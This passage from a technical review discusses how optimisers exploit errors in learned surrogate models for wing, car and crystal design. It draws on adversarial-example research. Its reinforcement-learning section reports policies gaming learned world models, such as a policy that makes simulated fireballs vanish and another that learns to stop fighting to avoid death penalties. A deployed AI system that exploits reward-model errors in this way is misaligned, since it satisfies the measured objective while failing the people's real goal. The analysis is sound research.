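The first two steps improve the wing, and every later step makes it worse. The surrogate's prediction rises by 0.25 at every step, so it doesn't show where the wing starts to get worse. The search stops only when it reaches the limit at x = 3. In *ROOT*, Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025) say the main challenge of searching on a surrogate is that its errors can grow as the search moves away from the data.

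### Accurate values with inaccurate gradients

The line's slope is wrong even inside the training range. The true slope is 2 − 2x, which falls from 2 at x = 0 to zero at x = 1. At x = 1 the predicted value is off by only 0.17, but the surrogate still slopes upwards where the true objective is flat. R² and the other usual metrics compare values, so they do not measure the error in slope.

The mismatch can be much worse. Suppose another surrogate predicts f(x) + 0.01 sin(500x), which is the true curve with a tiny ripple. Its values are never off by more than 0.01, and its R² between 0 and 1 is 0.9994. But its slope is off by up to 5, while the true slope in that range is never above 2. A gradient search that starts at x = 0.2 and takes very small steps would stop at the top of a ripple less than 0.013 away. An optimiser that instead compared predictions across the whole range and chose the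 highest would end up within 0.02 of the best true value.

Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, prove a bound on the error of an optimum found with a surrogate. It depends on the surrogate's errors in both its values and its derivatives. A simple case shows why derivatives matter. Suppose the engineer wants to minimise f, and f curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least μ. The search on the surrogate stops at a design x̂ where ∇f̂ is zero. If x* is the true optimum, then

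‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ ‖∇f(x̂)‖/μ = ‖∇f(x̂) − ∇f̂(x̂)‖/μ.

The distance from the true optimum depends on the gradient error at x̂, not on the value error. For example, adding 100 to every prediction would make the values wrong without moving the optimum. Yao and colleagues also need accurate values because their surrogate predicts a whole field, and the slope of the objective usually depends on both the field and its derivatives.

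Their remedy is to train on the simulator's derivatives as well as its outputs. On three kinds of equation, including those for fluid flow, this made their neural operators more accurate for the same number of training runs. The method requires a simulator that can supply derivatives. Engineers who have only a table of past results must infer the derivatives from differences between designs, which is hard with few results. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on a test function with four variables and found that its gradient error rose significantly as they cut the training set from 8,000 examples.

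### More variables and more directions

A search over n design variables can combine many small errors in the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's slope is wrong by m in every variable, too high in some and too low in others. If each variable changes by a small amount ε, up or down at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total error is typically about √n × εm. If each change instead goes in the direction that increases the overestimate, the errors add up to n × εm. That is four times the typical random error for the U-shaped metal channel with 16 parameters, and 100 times for a mesh with 10,000 coordinates that the optimiser can move separately.

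An optimiser follows the surrogate's gradient, which is the true gradient plus the error. The true gradient may be the larger part far from any good design, but it is close to zero near one, so there the optimiser mostly follows the error.

The same arithmetic appears in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier. Their linear classifier had an error rate of 1.6 per cent when telling handwritten threes from sevens. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99 per cent. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6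 per cent in its wrong answers. Training on images with random noise still left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how much the number of dimensions matters to adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that they occur when a classifier's boundary lies close to the data, however many dimensions there are, and uses images with only two dimensions to make the case. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved that on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, even a small error rate puts a typical input close to a misclassified one, whatever the model. If the same holds for surrogates, large errors could lie close to ordinary designs even when the average error is low, but a proof about one artificial dataset can't establish that.

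Adversarial attacks are also an imperfect comparison for design, because an attacker keeps the changes small so that the correct label stays the same. An optimiser can change a wing completely, which changes its true drag too. A closer comparison is an image built from scratch to score highly on a classifier. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. The mosaic looks nothing like a cat, much as the airfoils from the NeuralFoil search were not useful wings.

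### What a fixed dataset can teach

Offline optimisation means searching for a better design using only past simulator results. The straight-line example shows one limit of this approach. A second objective could equal the first, 2x − x², up to x = 1 and then follow 1 + (x − 1)², with a smooth join between the two pieces. Both objectives give the same simulator results between 0 and 1, but at x = 3 the first is −3 and the second is 5. No method can tell from the results between 0 and 1 which objective is the true one. A cautious engineer would choose x = 1, where both objectives equal 1.

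Even when the data cover the whole design space, a surrogate can be accurate nearly everywhere and still lack the information that an optimiser needs. A class of functions is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if a reasonable number of random examples is very likely to give a surrogate with a low average error. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that PAC learnability is not enough for optimisation. One proof constructs bowl-shaped (convex) functions with values between 0 and 1. They are PAC learnable, and an optimiser that can query them finds the minimum easily. But no method that uses a reasonable number of random examples can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The position of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the examples almost never reveal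 the critical part of that grouping. Mathematicians designed these functions as worst cases, and real wings may be much easier to optimise from data.

Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy along the optimiser's path is enough for several kinds of problem. For gradient descent on a convex function, the average of the designs visited has a regret of at most

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

G is the steepest true slope, D is the greatest distance between two allowed designs, T is the number of steps, and ζ is the largest gradient error at any design the search visits. More steps shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. If the engineer minimises −f, the straight-line example becomes a convex problem with D = 3 and G = 4. If the largest gradient error on the path were 0.1, the second term would be 0.3. But the line's gradient error reaches 5 at x = 3, so the second term is 15, which makes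 the bound uninformative because the true values differ by at most 4.

This result is hard to use in practice because the path depends on the surrogate, and checking the surrogate's accuracy along that path requires the simulator. Qian and colleagues built a method that learns from plausible search paths through old data, and it had the best average rank of 25 methods on five standard design tasks. They say the theory motivated the method but does not guarantee that it works.

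Lyu and colleagues ask how often surrogates trained with a regression loss or a ranking loss would rank a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. The regression loss, which is the usual choice, penalises the squared error of each prediction. The ranking loss penalises the surrogate for putting the worse of two designs first.

With regression, suppose the true values of the two designs differ by at least γ. The surrogate can reverse them only if it is off by at least γ/2 on one of them. The chance of an error that large is at most the mean squared error divided by γ²/4, so

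chance of a reversal ≤ (4/γ²) × (MSE on near-optimal designs + MSE on the others).

If γ is 0.1, the multiplier is 400, and even a small squared error guarantees very little. The bound for a ranking loss has no such multiplier:

chance of a reversal ≤ reversals in training + complexity + sampling error + mismatch.

The complexity term is larger for more flexible surrogates, but both it and the sampling error usually shrink as the training set grows. The mismatch term is the difference between the training pairs and the pairs that matter, each of which contains a near-optimal design and a worse one. Lyu and colleagues bound it by the average distance that the training designs would have to move to match the designs in those pairs. More data of the same kind do not reduce this distance, so the mismatch eventually dominates the bound.

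According to Lyu and colleagues, the advantage of ranking depends on γ being small, the surrogate ranking its training pairs well and the mismatch being moderate. Their final bound for regression leaves out the mismatch term, although regression has the same mismatch, so the two bounds are not fully comparable. The straight line shows that a ranking loss can't fix the mismatch by itself. The true objective rises all the way from 0 to 1, so the line orders every training pair correctly and its ranking loss is zero, but the optimiser still chooses x = 3.

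Lyu and colleagues also conclude that offline optimisation must be unreliable when the near-optimal designs are far from the data, but their bound does not prove this, because an upper limit on the error allows large errors without making them inevitable. In one of their own experiments, they trained surrogates on only the worst 60 per cent of designs for a two-variable test function with three equally good optima. A surrogate with the regression loss flattened the landscape and missed at least one of the optima, but a surrogate with their ranking method, which mostly compares good designs in the data with worse ones, recovered all three. Ranking errors still rose with distance from the data for every method they tested. Extrapolation can work if the function continues the pattern in the data, but the data alone can't confirm that it does.

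With an ordinary fully connected network as the surrogate, the ranking method had the best average rank of the seven methods in the main comparison, on the same five design tasks that Qian and colleagues used. The score for each task was the true value of the best of 128 proposed designs, so a method can score well even if most of its proposals are poor, which matters to an engineer who can build only one.

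### Plans and policies inside a learned model

In reinforcement learning, the surrogate is often a model of how a system changes over time, called a dynamics model or world model. A planner uses the model to search for a sequence of actions with a high predicted reward. Training can also use the model's simulated experience alone to adjust a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in each state. In both cases the optimiser's choices determine which states the model has to predict.

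Errors can build up over the rollout even before any optimisation. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After T steps, the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound on the accumulated error is 0.15 after 15 steps and 0.5 after 50. With L = 1.1, it is 0.32 after 15 steps and 11.6 after 50. A planner makes large errors more likely because it tends to select sequences whose errors add up to improve the predicted score.

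A trained network makes the same error in the reward every time it receives the same input. More rollouts would not average that error away, and the policy can learn to return to that input. Random errors are less of a problem. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one common training method, reward noise with zero mean does not bias the policy's gradient, and its effect shrinks with more rollouts.

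An early experiment shows this effect. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a recurrent neural network on 10,000 games of random play in a video game where monsters throw fireballs. An evolutionary optimiser then trained a small policy to survive as long as possible inside the network's version of the game. In early trials, it found policies that moved so as to stop the simulated monsters from firing or to make fireballs disappear as they formed, tricks that don't work in the real game.

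Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the "temperature", which controls how much randomness the network adds to its predictions. The scores are the average number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the policies with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. However, *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, explains that at a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the policy does. The optimiser did not have to find an error to score well at that temperature, so the disappearing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the largest score gap in the table.

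Tian and colleagues measured this effect as a search progressed. They tested published world models that predict future image features. In one task, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, the planner sampled 300 action sequences and kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, then sampled the next round's sequences around those. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round on 148 problems. The success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, the success rate was 28 per cent.

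After 10 rounds, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between candidate plans carried over to the true cost, but after 20 rounds only 44 per cent did. The predicted cost didn't help distinguish failed plans from successful ones. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data raised the final success rate only to 52 per cent. On another task it didn't reduce the problem at all, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

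The door task was an unusually bad case. Its training data contained faulty position labels, and the model had learned to underestimate how far an action moves the agent. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised the success rate to 82 per cent. Exploitation was common but not universal across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8 per cent.

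Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested much longer rollouts. The surrogate was a small transformer with a memory for each unit, trained to imitate a battle game between two teams of five heroes. A policy trained inside this model in rollouts of 1,400 steps, and after every update it played 60 real games from one side against the game's standard opponent. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins, then fell to eight or fewer within six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked the collapse. The real games showed that the policy was learning to stop fighting, because the model gave too much reward for safe play and the training reward penalised deaths.

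The model's predictions of how often towers fall were well calibrated on its original training games. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred. Kieto also ran a controlled comparison of two ways to continue training a policy that won 53 per cent of its games. Training inside the original model lowered the win rate to 49 per cent, while the same training inside a model that had also learned from the policy's own games raised it to 58 per cent. Greater accuracy in the states that the policy visited therefore increased the win rate by about nine percentage points (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 14.7).

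Short rollouts seem to reduce the risk. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing upright. It suggests that the short planning horizon prevented exploitation, and that replanning at every step may also have helped. The result comes from one task with three training runs, and the paper did not vary the horizon to test the explanation.

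### What is particular to graph neural networks

These experiments used other kinds of network. The outcome could be different for graph neural networks, partly because they apply the same local calculations everywhere. A new shape made of familiar local parts may therefore be less out-of-distribution for a graph network than for a model that takes the whole shape as one input. Kunz and Choudhary's steel-plate model fits this idea, since it did much better than a random forest on a hexagonal hole. But it failed on the large J, and Kunz and Choudhary chose both shapes themselves rather than finding them by search.

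The 2018 swimming robot test comes closest to an optimiser's behaviour. In it, the graph network predicted the robot's movements under a trained controller more accurately than an ordinary network did. This supports the idea that local rules transfer, but the controller had not been optimised against either model.

Shared calculations could also make exploitation worse. If the network underestimates the drag of a small surface feature by 0.1 per cent of the total, an optimiser could repeat the feature in 100 places and gain a false reduction of about 10 per cent, because the errors would all have the same sign and add up. This is a prediction from how the networks work, and none of the studies described so far has tested it.

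The second feature is limited reach. With k rounds of message passing, the gradient of a node's prediction with respect to any input more than k edges away is exactly zero. Suppose a change to the nose of a wing lowers the drag there but raises it near the tail. If the tail is out of reach, the surrogate predicts only the reduction, and an optimiser will favour the change. The airfoil model by Wong and colleagues had a very short reach. Adding coarser copies of the mesh, or input features that describe the whole shape, can reduce this problem.

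Tests suggest that a graph network's limited reach can reduce its accuracy. The crash model by Li and colleagues, for example, became more accurate when its node labels included distances across the part. But such tests measured errors on designs the researchers chose, so they do not show whether an optimiser would find and exploit the missing long-range effects.

Training with random noise may not do much to stop an optimiser from exploiting a surrogate's errors. It makes the rollouts of GNS and MeshGraphNets more stable, but Goodfellow and colleagues found in their experiments that random noise gave image classifiers almost no protection against input changes chosen to mislead them. To find out whether graph networks are any different, researchers would have to train several architectures on the same simulator runs, run the same optimiser on each, and test the chosen designs in the simulator.

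## What happened when optimised designs were rerun in the simulator

The direct way to test a surrogate for design work is to optimise designs with it, run them in the simulator and compare its predictions with the simulator's results. The most favourable evidence for graph neural networks is *Inverse Design for Fluid-Structure Interactions using Graph Network Simulators*, a 2022 DeepMind study by Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues, in which designs optimised through a graph network also scored well in the simulator. Tests of other kinds of surrogate have had more mixed results, including a wing with negative predicted drag and a car whose tail nearly touched the road.

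### Steering water with a graph network

The surrogate combined the methods of GNS and MeshGraphNets. Allen and colleagues trained it only to predict the next time step, with no information about the design tasks. To improve a design, their program placed it in the scene, ran a rollout, scored the final state and computed how that score would change with each design variable. This required backpropagating through as many as 300 steps.

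In the two-dimensional tasks, the design was either a bar with many joints that had to catch falling water or carry it to a distant point, or a grid of separate bars that had to funnel the water to a target. The optimiser set 16 to 36 angles in the main tests. For comparison, the researchers ran a sampling method that tries 20 designs at a time and concentrates on the best ones. They ran it on both the graph network and the original simulator, which could not supply gradients.

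When the final designs were rerun in the simulator, those found by gradient search on the graph network scored 3.9 to 37.5 per cent higher than those found by sampling on the simulator itself. With 48 joints, the difference was 126.5 per cent. The surrogate can't be more accurate than the simulator it imitates, so the advantage came from the gradients.

In the much larger three-dimensional task, water poured from a pipe onto a landscape made of a 25 × 25 grid of heights. The optimiser adjusted these 625 heights to send the stream in a chosen direction or split it between pools. For two pools, the gradient search reached a reward of 0.90 in the simulator and the sampling method reached 0.01.

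An earlier version of the study, *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022), compares the predicted rewards with the rewards from the simulator reruns. The two matched closely for the landscapes, for the good designs from the gradient search as well as the poor ones from sampling. In the two-dimensional tasks, the graph network slightly overestimated the reward, as expected when a search selects designs for their high predictions. The gap was larger for the grid of bars.

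Part of that larger gap came from errors in the simulator. With many obstacles close together, the simulator's water sometimes got stuck in openings it should have flowed through. The graph network had learned from simpler scenes where this did not happen, so its water kept flowing. Allen and colleagues consider the network's rollouts more realistic and suggest that its designs might work better in the real world, but they did not build any to test this. Rerunning a design normally means treating the simulator's result as correct, which here would count some of the simulator's errors against the surrogate.

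### Why the graph network coped with new shapes

The training data for the two-dimensional tasks came from the original GNS study and consisted of 1,000 runs in which a block of water fell onto one to four straight bars. None of these runs contained a curved bar or a large grid of obstacles, yet the optimiser found working designs of both kinds without further training.

The new shapes were more like the training shapes than they look, because each curved bar was a chain of straight pieces. A bar with 16 joints was 0.8 units long, so each piece was about 0.05 units long, while the graph network connected only particles within 0.015 units of each other. Most water particles near the bar therefore had neighbours along a single straight piece, much as in training. Because the network applies the same local calculations everywhere, it should be able to handle such shapes.

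Allen and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the network absolute positions instead of relative ones, and the designs became worse at every rollout length. Training without random noise also made the designs much worse, particularly in long rollouts. Noise could have helped simply by making the rollouts more accurate. The experiment does not show whether it also makes a network harder to exploit, and noise gave image classifiers little protection against adversarial changes.

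With 625 heights to adjust, the optimiser could also have repeated a small local error across the landscape. The predicted and rerun rewards matched closely, which suggests that the optimiser gained little this way. However, the reward penalised rough landscapes, which would have discouraged a pattern of small repeated bumps.

Designs improved as the rollout grew to 225 steps, which gave the water more time to settle, but began to get worse with longer rollouts. By contrast, in the tests that tracked designs during optimisation, the gradient-based designs kept improving as the optimisation continued.

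### An airfoil and an ensemble

Predicting drag requires more precision than predicting the position of water. In their third test, Allen and colleagues used a graph network that predicted the steady flow around an airfoil in one pass, with 20 rounds of message passing on a mesh of 4,158 nodes. The optimiser moved ten control points to reduce drag, with penalties for changing the lift or making the airfoil's area too small or too large.

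DAFoam, a specialised solver that computes gradients by the adjoint method, finds nearly optimal shapes for this task. Its airfoil had a drag coefficient of 0.01902. A search with one graph network produced an airfoil with a slightly rounder nose and a drag coefficient of 0.01919, about 0.9 per cent higher than DAFoam's. A search that averaged the gradients of five graph networks reached 0.01898.

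The five networks formed an ensemble, a group of surrogates trained separately. Averaging their gradients partly cancels an error in one network unless the others share it. But Allen and colleagues divided their 10,000 training simulations into five separate blocks and trained one network on each, so the ensemble learned from five times as much data as a single network. Comparing the two therefore does not separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of more data. The ensemble's 0.2 per cent lead over DAFoam is also too small to mean much, because the lift requirement was imposed as a penalty and not as a strict limit.

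On a GPU, the search took 21 seconds with one network and 62 seconds with five, compared with 1,021 seconds for DAFoam on an eight-core workstation. The network times exclude the 10,000 simulations and the training. For a single airfoil, DAFoam would need less computation overall.

The airfoil task was a favourable setting for a surrogate because the training airfoils were random variations within the design space that the optimiser searched, with a thousand for every control point. The result shows that a graph network can be accurate enough to optimise drag under those conditions. The water tasks better test its ability to handle new shapes.

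### The same landscapes with a different surrogate

Allen and colleagues also trained a more conventional surrogate on the landscape task, a ResNet-18, which is a network designed for images. It took the grid of heights as a picture and predicted the reward directly. It learned from the same 1,000 landscapes as the graph network, and they trained a separate copy for each of eight target directions.

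On ordinary test landscapes, the ResNet was accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.0070. When the same kind of gradient search used it to choose designs, the results were very different:

| Landscapes | Reward the ResNet predicted | Reward in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the ResNet | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| Chosen with the graph network | 0.33 | 1.21 |

The ResNet overestimated the value of designs optimised using it almost threefold. Its mean squared error on these designs was 0.615, so a typical error was about nine times as large as on the test landscapes. This is a case of surrogate exploitation, and unlike many reported cases, it includes a measurement of the true value.

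The second row shows a different failure, in which the ResNet gave a low score to the graph network's landscapes, although they were three times as good as its own. Even if an engineer had added them to the candidates, the ResNet would have ranked them below its own designs. Rerunning the ResNet's designs in the simulator would have exposed the overestimates but would not have revealed that much better landscapes existed.

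The graph network's success may not be due to its architecture alone, because the two surrogates also differed in what they were trained to predict. The graph network learned how water moves from one step to the next, and each training run gave it many examples of particles hitting a surface. The ResNet received one reward for each landscape and direction. A graph network trained to predict only the reward might have failed as the ResNet did, and an image network trained to predict the water's motion might have done better. Allen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to learning the dynamics rather than the task.

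### How far a search moves from the training data

The ResNet failed outside its training distribution, and other work shows how quickly an ordinary design search can leave a training distribution. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,405 airfoils that optimisers had generated during design searches. They measured each one's average distance to the five most similar airfoils in a training set of 27,117 shapes.

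They then divided the result by a threshold that only 1 per cent of the training airfoils exceed when each is compared with the rest of the training set in the same way. On this scale, the median training airfoil was at 0.24 and the median airfoil from the searches was at 6.90. The threshold was exceeded by 99.6 per cent of the airfoils from the searches.

These were intermediate designs, many of which the optimiser later discarded. In the one search that Lei and colleagues show in detail, the best designs were also beyond the threshold, but some of the discarded ones were much farther out. The optimiser moved away from the training data in that search because it was exploring, and because some of the better airfoils were there. Surrogate errors played no part, since the simulator itself scored the designs.

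The surrogate in this study was a diffusion transformer, which builds up its prediction of the flow over several passes. Its pressure predictions kept the right broad pattern on many unfamiliar airfoils, so distance from the training data does not by itself make a prediction wrong. The errors in drag could still be large. In 5 per cent of the test cases, the error in the drag coefficient exceeded 0.0047, or 47 "counts" (aerodynamicists call 0.0001 one count).

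### A small gap and a poor design

Lei and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search with this surrogate on two tasks. Each search started with 64 designs and produced 32 more in each of 50 generations. They also paired the surrogate with a solver that corrected its predictions, but the results here are for the surrogate alone. The first task was to minimise the average drag of an airfoil at three speeds slightly under three-quarters of the speed of sound.

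The surrogate's predictions differed from the simulator's by an average of only 2.92 drag counts for the designs that the researchers re-evaluated, a good result by the usual comparison. But the final airfoils had about 13.7 counts more drag than those from searches that used the simulator throughout, a gap more than four times the average prediction error.

Ma and Zhao's identity for regret explains how this can happen. Regret depends on the errors for both the chosen design and the best one, but rerunning the chosen design measures only the first error. Lei and colleagues found that the surrogate led the search towards plausible airfoils like those in its training data. It probably underrated some better but less familiar shapes, as the ResNet did with the graph network's landscapes.

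A small error in the surrogate also made an unacceptable airfoil appear acceptable. The task set a lower limit of −0.092 on the pitching moment, which measures how strongly the airflow turns the nose up or down. For one candidate, the surrogate predicted −0.09181, just within the limit, but the simulator gave −0.09226, just outside it, a difference of about half a per cent.

The second task was to find the airfoil with the highest ratio of lift to drag for a drone on Mars. Mars's very thin atmosphere changes how air flows over a wing by lowering the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity. The Reynolds number was 20,000 in this task, while the lowest value in the training data was about 2.2 million. The airfoil also had to be extremely thin, with a thickness of at most 2 per cent of its length.

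Here the surrogate made impossible predictions, including a drag coefficient of −0.156 for one candidate, which would mean that the air was pulling the wing forwards. When Lei and colleagues reran the final designs in the simulator, they still found that four of the six searches had produced an acceptable airfoil. The surrogate's predictions evidently contained some useful information about which shapes were better, even where the values made no physical sense, and limits on thickness and curvature kept the search among reasonable shapes.

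The first task mainly changed the airfoil's shape, while the Mars task changed both the shape and the physical conditions. A failure on the Mars task is therefore weak evidence of how the surrogate would handle a new airfoil under familiar conditions.

### Cars that no one could rerun

In the ShapeBench tests by Fazliani and colleagues, four optimisers found almost the same car, and it was visibly unrealistic. They could change 20 features of an estate car, such as its length and bonnet angle, to reduce its drag. The surrogate was a Transolver trained on 1,200 simulations from a public dataset of cars, and its average error on test cars was 2.4 per cent.

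A gradient method, a Bayesian method, a particle swarm and a search guided by a language model all reached a predicted drag coefficient of about 0.065, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for most production cars. The rear of the predicted car drooped almost to the road, and 13 of the 20 features had reached the edge of their allowed range.

All four optimisers searched the same surrogate, so they could all find the same error. Their agreement shows only that they were working properly and is not evidence that the car was good.

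The limits on each feature did not keep the search within the training distribution either, because a combination of ordinary values can still be far from anything in the data. Suppose the training cars were spread evenly over the allowed range of every feature. A given car would have a one in ten chance of being in the tenth of one range nearest the end the optimiser preferred. The chance of this happening for all 13 features would be one in ten trillion, so a training set of 1,200 cars would almost certainly contain no such car.

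The true drag of this car is unknown. The dataset's creators ran their simulations under a restricted software licence and released only the results, so Fazliani and colleagues had no matching simulator. When they narrowed the allowed ranges, even more features moved to the limits. This is strong evidence that the surrogate had no realistic optimum, but it doesn't show how large the error was.

### A wing that breaks a basic limit

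Another ShapeBench task involved a blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wings form one continuous surface. The surrogate, BlendedNet, predicts the pressure and friction at each point of the surface from that point's position, the aircraft's shape and the flight conditions, without using a graph network.

When Fazliani and colleagues used optimisers to minimise total drag, the resulting aircraft had a very small wingspan for its size. Its aspect ratio (wingspan squared divided by wing area) was about 1.02. The predicted drag coefficient was between 0.003 and 0.004, compared with about 0.027 for a reference design.

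This prediction can be checked without a simulator. A wing produces some drag simply by producing lift, and classical theory gives the smallest possible amount for a flat wing:

lift-induced drag ≥ C_L² / (π × aspect ratio).

The lift coefficient, C_L, averaged 0.206 in this task. With an aspect ratio of 1.02, this gives a minimum induced drag coefficient of 0.0132. The surrogate predicted a total drag coefficient less than a third of that minimum, even though total drag includes induced drag.

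Fazliani and colleagues next required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5, and the predicted drag rose to between 0.006 and 0.007. The formula gives a minimum of 0.0054 at that aspect ratio, which leaves almost nothing for friction and other sources of drag. The constraint had ruled out one impossible design, but the optimisers had found another at a different edge of the design space.

The same team had earlier minimised friction alone, and most of the optimisers agreed on a narrow, swept-back aircraft without such obvious signs of exploitation. Total drag also includes pressure, whose forward and backward pushes largely cancel, so small errors in predicted pressure can make the total far too low. Minimising total drag will therefore steer an optimiser towards shapes with these errors.

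### Airfoils with a working simulator

Fazliani and colleagues could use XFOIL to rerun designs from NeuralFoil, the surrogate that had given meaningless airfoils very high scores in an unconstrained search. In these tests they constrained the airfoil's shape and the surrogate's confidence. Each of the 18 design variables could still vary widely, but designs that broke a constraint received a large penalty.

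The first task was to maximise the ratio of lift to drag at one flight condition. Four optimisers found designs with predicted ratios from 255 to 364, and a gradient method then refined the best design from each. The four refined designs were nearly the same airfoil, with a predicted ratio of about 360. XFOIL gave 327, about 9 per cent lower. For some other designs from the search, the predicted ratio and XFOIL's differed by up to 18 per cent.

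A 9 per cent gap is much larger than expected from NeuralFoil's tests, where its average error in drag was only 0.37 per cent for ordinary smooth flow. Part of the gap comes from optimising the ratio of lift to drag. If a surrogate predicts lift 4 per cent too high and drag 4 per cent too low, the ratio is over 8 per cent too high, and a search for the highest ratio favours airfoils with both of these errors. The best airfoil was also strongly curved and close to the limit on confidence, where Fazliani and colleagues expect NeuralFoil to be least reliable.

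The second task was to minimise drag averaged over six flight conditions, each with a fixed amount of lift. NeuralFoil and XFOIL differed by at most 0.5 per cent on the designs from the four best optimisers, and by 2.67 per cent on the design from the fifth. The five designs ranked in the same order under both programs.

This task gave the optimiser fewer ways to exploit the surrogate's errors. It could not gain from an overestimate of lift, because the lift was fixed, and an error at one condition counted for only part of the average. The resulting airfoil was also thinner and less curved. The two tasks also used different speeds and air conditions, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

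Even with the 9 per cent gap, the first airfoil may still be close to the best one available, since an engineer who knew about the gap could correct the predicted value without changing the design. A direct search in XFOIL would show how far the airfoil falls short of the best one. This is practical for an airfoil but not for most of the aircraft in the benchmark.

ShapeBench includes one graph network, VortexNet, but its basic design task has only two variables, which leaves an optimiser little room to find unusual designs. The task is therefore a weak test of whether an optimiser can exploit a graph network's errors.

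### A search inside the range of the data

Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) report a more successful car search in *CANTO*. The paper is named after a transformer that takes the curved surfaces of a computer-aided design file as input, without converting them to a mesh. The researchers used the model to reduce the drag of the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape common in aerodynamic research. The optimiser controlled six dimensions, including the body's length and the slope at the back.

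The researchers required a minimum volume, limited the lift, and kept each dimension within the dataset's range. The search started from the lowest-drag design in the dataset that met these constraints and followed the surrogate's gradients from there. They repeated the search for a series of minimum volumes.

The final designs had 4.4 to 20.4 per cent less drag than the best designs in the dataset that met the same limits. Leibovici and colleagues reran them with the simulator set-up that had produced the training data. The predictions were within 2.2 per cent of the simulator's values, and every design met the lift limit. The improvements were larger than the errors, as they must be before an engineer can trust a surrogate to find a better design.

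Improving on the designs in the dataset is fairly easy, because nobody had optimised them and, at a given volume, only a few may have met the lift limit. The study did not compare its designs with the result of a search in the simulator, so its reruns measure the improvement and the prediction error but not the regret.

This search also differed from the ShapeBench car search in having six variables instead of 20, a simpler shape, a minimum volume and a limit on lift. Both surrogates were transformers and both searches had limits on every variable, so neither feature can explain why only one search succeeded.

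### Searching for stable crystals

Graph networks have had their largest test in the search for new crystals. Each node represents an atom, and edges join atoms that are close together. The simulator is usually density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of a crystal's energy. A crystal counts as stable if no other known material, or mixture of materials, with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Researchers measure how far a crystal's energy is above or below the lowest energy among these competitors, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

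In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that used graph networks to select candidates for these calculations. They generated candidates by replacing elements in known crystals, among other methods, and used the networks to discard those with unpromising energies. They ran the quantum-mechanical calculation on the rest, added the results to the training data and repeated the process over six rounds.

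At the start, fewer than 6 per cent of the candidates selected by structure turned out to be stable. By the end, more than 80 per cent did, and the networks' average error had fallen to 11 meV per atom. A surrogate's first choices can be poor when it selects from a huge number of unfamiliar candidates, but thousands of corrections from the simulator can greatly improve them.

The campaign found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known materials. Many of these competed with one another, and 381,000 remained stable when the researchers added all the new crystals to the comparison. These totals come from quantum-mechanical calculations, not from the graph networks' predictions alone, so surrogate exploitation can't account for them.

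Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined a sample of the predicted crystals and found little evidence that any were new, credible and useful at once. Many were close relatives of known compounds, and some contained rare radioactive elements. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (736, according to the paper). Those syntheses support the predictions of stability but don't answer the objection about usefulness.

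### The disputed results of the A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted materials automatically. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from quantum-mechanical data produced by the Materials Project, a public database, and by Google DeepMind.

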